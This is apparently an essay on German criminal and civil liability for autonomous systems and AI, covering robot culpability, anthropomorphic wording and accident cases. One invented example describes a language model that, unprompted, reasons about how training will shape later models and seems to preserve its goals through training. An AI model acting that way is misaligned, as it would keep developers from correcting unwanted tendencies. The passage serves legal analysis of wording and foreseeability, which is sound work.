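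Teubner is right about these gaps, but closing them doesn't require a new legal subject. Parliament could make firms liable for any output of their software that would have been wrongful coming from an employee. Teubner objects that a helper under the civil code must have legal capacity, but parliament can change the code. Hilgendorf's remark about underestimating the legislator applies here too. Since Teubner makes the operator pay in the end, the two solutions could produce the same judgments. The choice between them would then depend largely on whether calling software a legal subject clarifies or misleads. Teubner gives up on personification where many algorithms are so closely networked that nobody can tell which of them acted, and proposes instead that the law create pools whose members share the risk.

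### Culpability

Culpability is harder to transfer to machines because it involves blame. In 1952 the Federal Court of Justice explained that the law may blame human beings because they are made for free, responsible, moral self-determination and can therefore choose right over wrong. This would exclude machines if it were read as a description of human beings, but Gleß and Weigend report that criminal lawyers had largely stopped reading it that way even before brain researchers began to challenge free will. When a court finds someone culpable, it applies the expectations that people have of each other and doesn't investigate neurons.

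Those expectations have changed over time. In 1474, a court in Basel tried a rooster and condemned it to death for laying an egg from which a basilisk was supposed to hatch. People might therefore one day blame robots too.

Simmler and Markwalder (2018) develop this thought in *Guilty Robots?*. They concentrate on a robot whose artificial intelligence has given it a momentum of its own, and set aside robots that were programmed to do harm, have faulty programs or follow a rule for moral dilemmas. Such a robot's programming still determines what it does, but nobody can trace the harm to a particular piece of programming. They see a similarity to free will, because we assume that a person's action has causes too, and attribute it to the person because we cannot trace those causes completely. In their view, blameworthiness is socially constructed, but not arbitrarily, since it has to serve the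 function of criminal law. A guilty robot would be possible if society came to regard robots as suitable bearers of responsibility, which they consider neither unrealistic nor unlikely.

The comparison with free will shows little by itself, because we cannot trace all the causes of a hailstorm either, and we do not blame the hail. Whether a machine can be blamed depends on what makes something a suitable bearer of responsibility. Gleß and Weigend propose that such a bearer must at least be able to judge its own past decisions by an ethical standard, because otherwise it cannot answer when someone reproaches it. They imagine a delivery drone that receives penalty points for flying over hospitals and learns to avoid them. They think blaming the drone would make sense only if the points did for it what ethical self-assessment does for a human being.

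In 2014 it was easy to say that no machine could answer a reproach. Today's chatbots apologise, give reasons and promise to do better, so a suitable reply no longer distinguishes people from machines. Lawyers who want to keep the ability to answer as a minimum requirement must say whether such a reply is enough or whether something has to lie behind it. If the reply is enough, the remaining obstacle to blaming machines is a convention. Otherwise it is a fact about machines that is difficult to establish.

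Hilgendorf's position on punishment changed between 2012 and 2018, though mainly on the punishment of people. In 2012 he saw no need for new criminal law. The 2018 slides list several possible responses to the Tay case, including an electronic person, followed by a question mark, and accepting that nobody is punishable. His summary keeps only one of them for criminal law, a possible new offence in the long run for those who release dangerous autonomous systems without adequate safeguards. He also stresses that strict liability has no place in criminal law. This fits his 2010 statement that there is no punishment without culpability, and it explains why he can treat the electronic person as a workable, if inferior, device in civil law without wanting to prosecute one.

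Most German authors still reject criminal liability for AI, both under present law and as a reform, as Spilgies (2026) reports in *Lasse Ferdinand Quarck*, a review of Quarck's 2025 book on AI in criminal law. Spilgies counts Simmler among them, citing a 2025 book, although Simmler was one of the two authors who had thought a guilty robot not unlikely. Quarck disagrees with the majority and wants to make "strong" AI, meaning AI with abilities equal to a human's, punishable as an electronic person. He argues that harm without any punishment would undermine trust in the law.

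Spilgies replies that this assumes what Quarck has to prove. People lose trust in a norm when someone they regard as responsible breaks it and goes unpunished. By Quarck's reasoning, the law would also have to punish small children. Spilgies also points out that Quarck changes his assumptions to suit each argument. To calm fears of dangerous AI, Quarck says programmers can prevent surprising behaviour. To establish culpability, he assumes the AI's behaviour is undetermined, and when he turns to punishment, he recommends reprogramming.

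The review's main criticism is that Quarck confuses facts with ascriptions. He says society ascribes intelligence, intention and culpability, but then looks for inner states that would make the ascription correct. Spilgies insists on choosing one or the other. That seems too strict, since a social practice can make an ascription depend on facts. A driving licence is an ascribed status, but the authority still tests the applicant's eyesight. Quarck would still have to say which facts count and why, and "awareness of consequences" is hard to test in a machine.

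Spilgies also defends Teubner against Quarck's complaint that mere agreement could turn anything into a legal subject, pointing out that Teubner's test sets definite conditions. But Spilgies doesn't conclude that robots can be guilty, because we ascribe culpability to those we treat as equals, and at present we don't treat robots that way. Someone can therefore accept everything Simmler and Markwalder wrote about social construction without concluding that any robot is guilty.

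### Human words for machines

Hilgendorf is cautious about anthropomorphic terms but does not call for banning them. In 2017 he only put a car's "decision" in quotation marks and raised a question in a footnote. He isn't always this careful, since the 2018 slides describe Tay as turning into a racist and a misogynist. His remarks suggest that the danger lies in inferring human properties from a human word, such as dignity from "person" or a will from "decide". That inference leads people to argue about conscious robots instead of settling practical questions, such as who is liable when automated parking instructions cause an accident. He wanted his 2012 conference to discuss questions of this kind.

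Matthias defends describing machines in human terms. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, he argues that we may describe something as having beliefs and goals if this is the simplest way to predict its behaviour correctly. Hardly anyone can follow a chess program's calculations, so we say that it wants to occupy a square or get its king out of danger. Matthias thinks that such a program already meets his conditions for responsibility, which include responding to reasons and having desires about one's own desires.

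Staudacher and Nida-Rümelin answer that a description can be useful without being literally true. We say that a thermostat "notices" the temperature because this is shorter than the literal description. A chess computer makes moves that suit a goal set from outside, and we can say so without claiming that it wants anything. Their argument is stronger on responsibility, but Matthias's point about prediction still holds and matters for systems more capable than chess computers.

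The choice of words can make a difference, as an invented example shows. A safety researcher reports that a large language model sometimes "considers", unprompted, how its actions during training will shape future models. The model seems to be "protecting" goals it "believes" its developers want, and the researcher warns that the same reasoning could preserve bad goals.

The finding can be restated without mental terms. During training, the model occasionally generated text about how its current outputs would affect later models, although nothing in the input prompted it. Some of this text attributed goals to the developers, and the outputs seemed suited to keeping later models in line with those goals. The same pattern could preserve an unwanted tendency that training is supposed to remove.

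This version keeps the observations and the warning, but it no longer suggests, as "considers" did, that the text helped cause the outputs. Researchers could restore that claim without mental terms by altering the text and checking whether the outputs change. The new version also loses the prediction implied by "believes". If a model believes something about its developers, we expect the belief to affect its behaviour in untested situations, and the new version doesn't create that expectation unless someone states it. It also drops the suggestion in "protecting" that the model cares about the goals, which is an improvement because the observed behaviour doesn't establish that.

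Suppose a later model causes harm because an unwanted tendency survived its training. The phrase "the model protected its goals" encourages a court to treat the machine as a person who intervened, as does the report that the forklift "decided" to take the aisle. The reworded version draws attention to the people who ran the training and could have read the text. But the mental wording may be more useful to the court in judging foreseeability, because a developer who had read that a model "considers" how training will change it could hardly claim that nobody could have expected the training to fail.

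## Who answers when an autonomous system causes harm?

German courts can punish only human beings, so after an accident involving a machine, prosecutors have to find a person who was careless. Hilgendorf's project on robotics and law started with a case of this kind. In Universität Würzburg's *Rechte und Pflichten von Robotern* (2010), an elderly man who has difficulty walking goes shopping in town in a wheelchair that finds its own way to the destination he enters. The wheelchair swerves round an obstacle, and a cyclist falls and suffers severe head injuries. The article leaves open whether the man, the manufacturer or the programmer is legally responsible.

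The likely offence is negligent bodily harm. The cyclist would not have fallen if the man had stayed at home, if the manufacturer had not sold the wheelchair, or if the programmer had written a different program, so causation doesn't help to choose between the three. They differ in what they could foresee and prevent. In a 2015 paper for the Deutscher Verkehrsgerichtstag, an annual congress of traffic lawyers in Goslar, Hilgendorf named two limits on the duty of care: permitted risk and the principle of trust, which allows people to rely on others to behave properly.

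### The man, the manufacturer and the programmer

The man could foresee in a general way that his wheelchair might hit someone, but it is less clear what he had to do about it. In Goslar, Hilgendorf warned against deriving the answer from a definition. He set Kant's concept of autonomy aside and defined an autonomous system as one that can handle problems intelligently in the individual case without human input. But he insisted that no legal duty follows from any such definition until parliament attaches one to it. Experts at the Federal Highway Research Institute had written that drivers "must" do certain things at certain levels of automation. Hilgendorf read this as a technical statement about what safe driving requires, not a rule of law. Calling the wheelchair "autonomous" therefore doesn't free the man from watching the path.

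Unless parliament intervenes, the courts decide how much care a user must take. Hilgendorf expected them to relax their demands only after automated vehicles had run almost faultlessly for a long time, as happened with lifts. Until then, drivers face what he calls the control dilemma, in which the law requires them to keep control even when the technology allows them to give it up. He proposed a clause under which drivers could meet their duties by using a suitable system as intended. Parliament went part of the way with a reform in 2017, which Hilgendorf (2017), in *Auf dem Weg zu einer Regulierung des automatisierten Fahrens*, called a workable basis but only a "small solution".

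The man in the wheelchair was probably careless if he had ignored earlier jolts, or if he saw the cyclist in time to press a stop button and didn't. If the swerve took half a second, he could not have prevented it. Susanne Beck, who had worked on the wheelchair project at Würzburg, goes further in the user's favour in *Die Diffusion strafrechtlicher Verantwortlichkeit durch Digitalisierung und Lernende Systeme* (2020). She cites estimates that a driver who only supervises a car needs 6 to 26 seconds to take over. She argues that the harder it is for people to go against a machine, the less the outcome counts as their work, and that in most cases the harm is primarily the machine's work.

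That last phrase carries the same risk as the report that the forklift "decided" to take the aisle. Beck could make her argument without it by saying only that the user had no real control, which leaves open whether the people who built the system had any.

The manufacturer is usually a company, and German criminal law does not punish companies, so prosecutors have to look for individuals inside it. *If Robots Cause Harm, Who Is to Blame?* (Gless, Silverman and Weigend, 2016) describes a producer's legal duties. Before the sale, the producer must test the product adequately and make sure it meets current scientific and technical standards. Afterwards, the producer must follow customers' complaints and, if necessary, warn users, recall the product or stop selling it. If several customers had reported that the wheelchair swerved suddenly, a manager who filed their letters without acting on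 them could be criminally liable for the cyclist's injuries, even though the original sale was lawful.

The programmer's responsibility depends on the details of the swerve. If the program checked the path ahead but not the space it was steering into, a careful programmer should have noticed the omission, because cyclists are common in towns. Beck gives a harder example, in which a self-driving taxi fails to detect a white lorry standing across the road because the sun is shining on its tarpaulin. The taxi hits the lorry, bounces off and badly injures a pedestrian. The programmer's failure to foresee this is no defence if a careful colleague would have foreseen it, but it may be one if only months of road tests would have revealed the problem and the programmer had no say over testing.

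Hilgendorf is strict about missing safeguards. In 2015 he considered sabotage the biggest problem with automated cars. If a hacker breaks into a car's computer and causes an accident, he would consider punishing both the hacker and the people who set the car's security standards. He doesn't excuse those people even though the hacker acted freely and maliciously. It would be strange to excuse them because a machine, rather than a person, caused the harm directly.

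### The Aschaffenburg case and permitted risk

In 2012 a driver had a stroke and lost consciousness as he approached Alzenau, a small town near Aschaffenburg in Bavaria. His car's lane-keeping assistant kept it on the road, and it entered the town at high speed and killed a young woman and her child. Without the assistant, the car would probably have left the road before it reached the town. No court convicted anyone at the manufacturer.

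The driver's unconscious movements were not an act in the legal sense, so he could be liable only for something he had done earlier, such as setting off despite clear symptoms. The manufacturer's position is more difficult than in the wheelchair case because the assistant apparently did what its engineers had built it to do, which was to keep the car in its lane.

Hilgendorf uses the case to argue that no technology is completely safe, so people who want to use it have to accept some of its risks. In his view, this holds only if manufacturers have done everything that can reasonably be expected to reduce those risks, including for cars already on the road. Permitted risk therefore helps to determine how much safety a manufacturer owes, and so where carelessness begins, but it doesn't excuse a careless manufacturer. Writing after the 2017 reform, Hilgendorf thought the most important practical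 problem was probably how to limit manufacturers' criminal liability in a transparent way.

The engineers could foresee that some driver would one day lose consciousness and that the assistant would then keep the car on the road. Their responsibility depends on whether they could reasonably have prevented the result, for instance with a system that detects an unresponsive driver and stops the car. If nobody could have built a reliable one when this car went on sale, the engineers have a good claim to permitted risk. Carmakers now sell such systems, so the same design would be much harder to defend today.

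In June 2016 Hilgendorf defended permitted risk before the Bundestag's committee on the digital agenda. *Kurze Beantwortung des Fragenkatalogs für das Fachgespräch* (Hilgendorf, 2016), his written statement, points out that beneficial devices such as seat belts, airbags and collision avoidance systems can also cause harm. But a seat belt mostly endangers its wearer, whereas the lane-keeping assistant in Alzenau endangered pedestrians, who had not chosen to use it. Because of this difference, Beck would permit less risk where a system endangers bystanders than where it endangers only people who chose to deal with it. Hilgendorf could reply that pedestrians also benefit if lane-keeping assistants stop cars from drifting onto pavements. The argument for permitted risk then depends on whether accident statistics show that pedestrians benefit enough.

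It is also unclear who decides which risks to permit. Hilgendorf told the committee that society should discuss this and that courts could then apply the results. That gives little guidance to engineers who need to know in advance whether selling a product could be a crime. His proposal for an "algorithm TÜV", named after the associations that inspect German cars, is more useful to them. Inspectors would check whether algorithms intended for especially risky or ethically difficult uses meet requirements settled in public. Beck explains that it matters who writes such requirements because courts often use technical standards to determine how much care is required. Few such standards exist for learning systems, and companies' internal guidelines mainly serve the companies.

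### Learned behaviour that nobody predicted

carhs' *Autos verklagen* (2018), a trade article on liability, describes a hypothetical case in which someone manipulates a future self-learning car, much as users manipulated the chatbot Tay. The car learns to accelerate at red lights and causes an accident. The manufacturer could argue that nobody foresaw this, but a prosecutor could answer that the manufacturer knew the car would learn unforeseen things and sold it anyway.

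Hilgendorf's statements mostly support the prosecutor's answer. In 2016 he told the Bundestag committee that people can manipulate self-learning algorithms by shaping the algorithms' surroundings, and he mentioned Tay. He warned that robots exchanging software through the cloud could spread contaminated algorithms worldwide very quickly, and concluded that people must be able to cut off communication between machines at any time. In 2018 he suggested that developers limit a system's learning capacity from the outset, which also assumes that they can expect it to learn something harmful. He seems to regard unpredictability as a foreseeable danger that developers have to contain. But he doesn't expect them to succeed every time, since he says in the carhs article that accidents are unavoidable. Permitted risk would cover the remaining danger if developers had taken reasonable precautions.

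Gless and colleagues argue that if the law excused operators (the people who make, program or own a robot) whenever the robot acted "on its own", nobody would be liable. If it treated every harm as foreseeable, operators would in effect face strict liability in criminal law. Gless and colleagues reject the excuse by comparing the operator to a zoo manager who lets a tiger out. The manager can't plead that tigers are wild and uncontrollable, because that is why the cage should have stayed shut.

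If the comparison were taken literally, manufacturers could never sell a learning car, just as the manager must never release the tiger. Gless and colleagues avoid this result by arguing that self-driving cars might reduce traffic deaths. Germany had 3,377 in 2014, mostly caused by human error. They therefore propose a lower duty of care for learning systems with large social benefits. Operators would have to use the best available knowledge and technology to build, test and monitor the machine, and take it off the market if they could not explain or fix a dangerous fault. If they did all this, they would not be liable for any remaining harm. The standard would be stricter for toys, which matter less to society.

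They also consider whether a robot could break the causal chain between its operator and the harm, as a second person sometimes does. They reject this because an apparently spontaneous swerve may come from careless programming, and because otherwise nobody would be liable. The first reason is good, but the second describes an unwelcome result without showing that any operator did something wrong.

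Beck finds a difficulty with foreseeability. The more autonomous and dangerous a system is, the easier it is to foresee that it will eventually injure someone, and the harder it is to foresee how. If the general prediction is enough for negligence, anyone who makes or uses such systems runs a high risk of punishment, but if the law requires a detailed prediction, manufacturers may escape liability because their machines are unpredictable. Beck would consider how probable, serious and specific the harm was rather than adopt either extreme.

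One way to make this more definite is to ask what someone would have needed to foresee to take a precaution. Suppose that for months, pedestrians at one crossing have always waited for the shuttle that learns every night. The shuttle begins to brake later there, and one morning it hits a child who runs into the road. Nobody could have predicted that it would learn this at this crossing, but its developers could have predicted that learning from ordinary days might reduce its safety margins. That was all they needed to foresee to set a minimum braking distance that the learning process could not change. If no reasonable limit or test would have caught the kind of learning that caused the harm, the developers were not negligent in failing to prevent it. This approach fits Hilgendorf's suggestion about limits on learning, although he did not put it in these terms.

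### Harm without a culprit

Even if the developers had a clear duty, a prosecutor has to prove who breached it. Beck lists the researcher, the programmer, the manufacturer, the seller and the user as possible defendants after an accident with an autonomous system, and for a driverless shuttle one could add the technical supervisor. Each may have contributed only a little, and the principle of trust allows each to rely on the others to some extent. Responsibility is diffuse in this way for many products, but learning systems make the problem worse because often nobody can establish afterwards what an output was based on or whether a person made a mistake. Beck says investigations of collective events usually focus on a few of those involved, sometimes because the evidence against them is better or the case attracts publicity. She wants critics to watch that choice closely.

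Hilgendorf was not much troubled by such gaps in criminal law. Before the Goslar congress, some participants had argued that automated driving might violate the principle of culpability. He replied that automation could reduce the number of offences clearly attributable to a human being without violating the principle. If such a reduction violated it, he added, so would every other form of crime prevention. The comparison is convincing for accidents that automation prevents, but not for those that still happen and leave nobody to convict. Gless and colleagues worry about this second group because they think public support for robots could collapse if nobody were liable for serious harm. But the principle of culpability doesn't require that there always be someone to punish, so these accidents don't undermine Hilgendorf's conclusion, even though his comparison doesn't cover them.

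He also recommended fitting cars with accident data recorders as standard. These would show whether the driver or the system was steering, and perhaps whether the driver had ignored a warning. They would be less useful for explaining why a trained network misclassified a lorry as open sky.

### Compensation

Hilgendorf did not accept the same gap in civil law. When the Bundestag committee asked how people could challenge decisions by robots, he suggested asking instead how to settle the damage and prevent such decisions. He wrote that it would hardly be defensible in a welfare state to leave victims with their losses because nobody could attribute the harm to a person or company. He therefore favoured extending strict liability, as he did again in 2018, and mentioned the electronic person as another possibility. In the same statement he ruled out criminal responsibility for machines, but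 not for manufacturers or programmers who cause harm intentionally or negligently.

His model was road traffic, where the keeper of a car is liable without fault, however automated the car is. After the accident in Alzenau, the victims' family could therefore claim compensation even if nobody had been careless. In 2015 Hilgendorf expected liability to shift from drivers to manufacturers, and he suggested reconsidering the upper limits on compensation. Parliament doubled them in 2017 for accidents caused by highly or fully automated driving functions, to ten million euros for deaths and injuries. The cyclist in the wheelchair case, by contrast, would have had to prove fault or a defective product, because in 2010 the keeper's strict liability did not apply to vehicles that could not exceed 20 kilometres an hour, which included most electric wheelchairs.

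The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes product liability claims easier for products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026. The injured person must still prove a defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that anyone was careless. If the claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or a causal link that the injured person has shown to be likely. The recitals add that a manufacturer who designs a product that can learn unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm this causes.

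Manufacturers keep one defence that resembles the argument about foreseeability. Unless a member state excludes it, they can avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time. It doesn't matter what an individual engineer knew. If the manufacturer still controls the product after the sale, for example by updating a wheelchair's software, the relevant time includes that later period.
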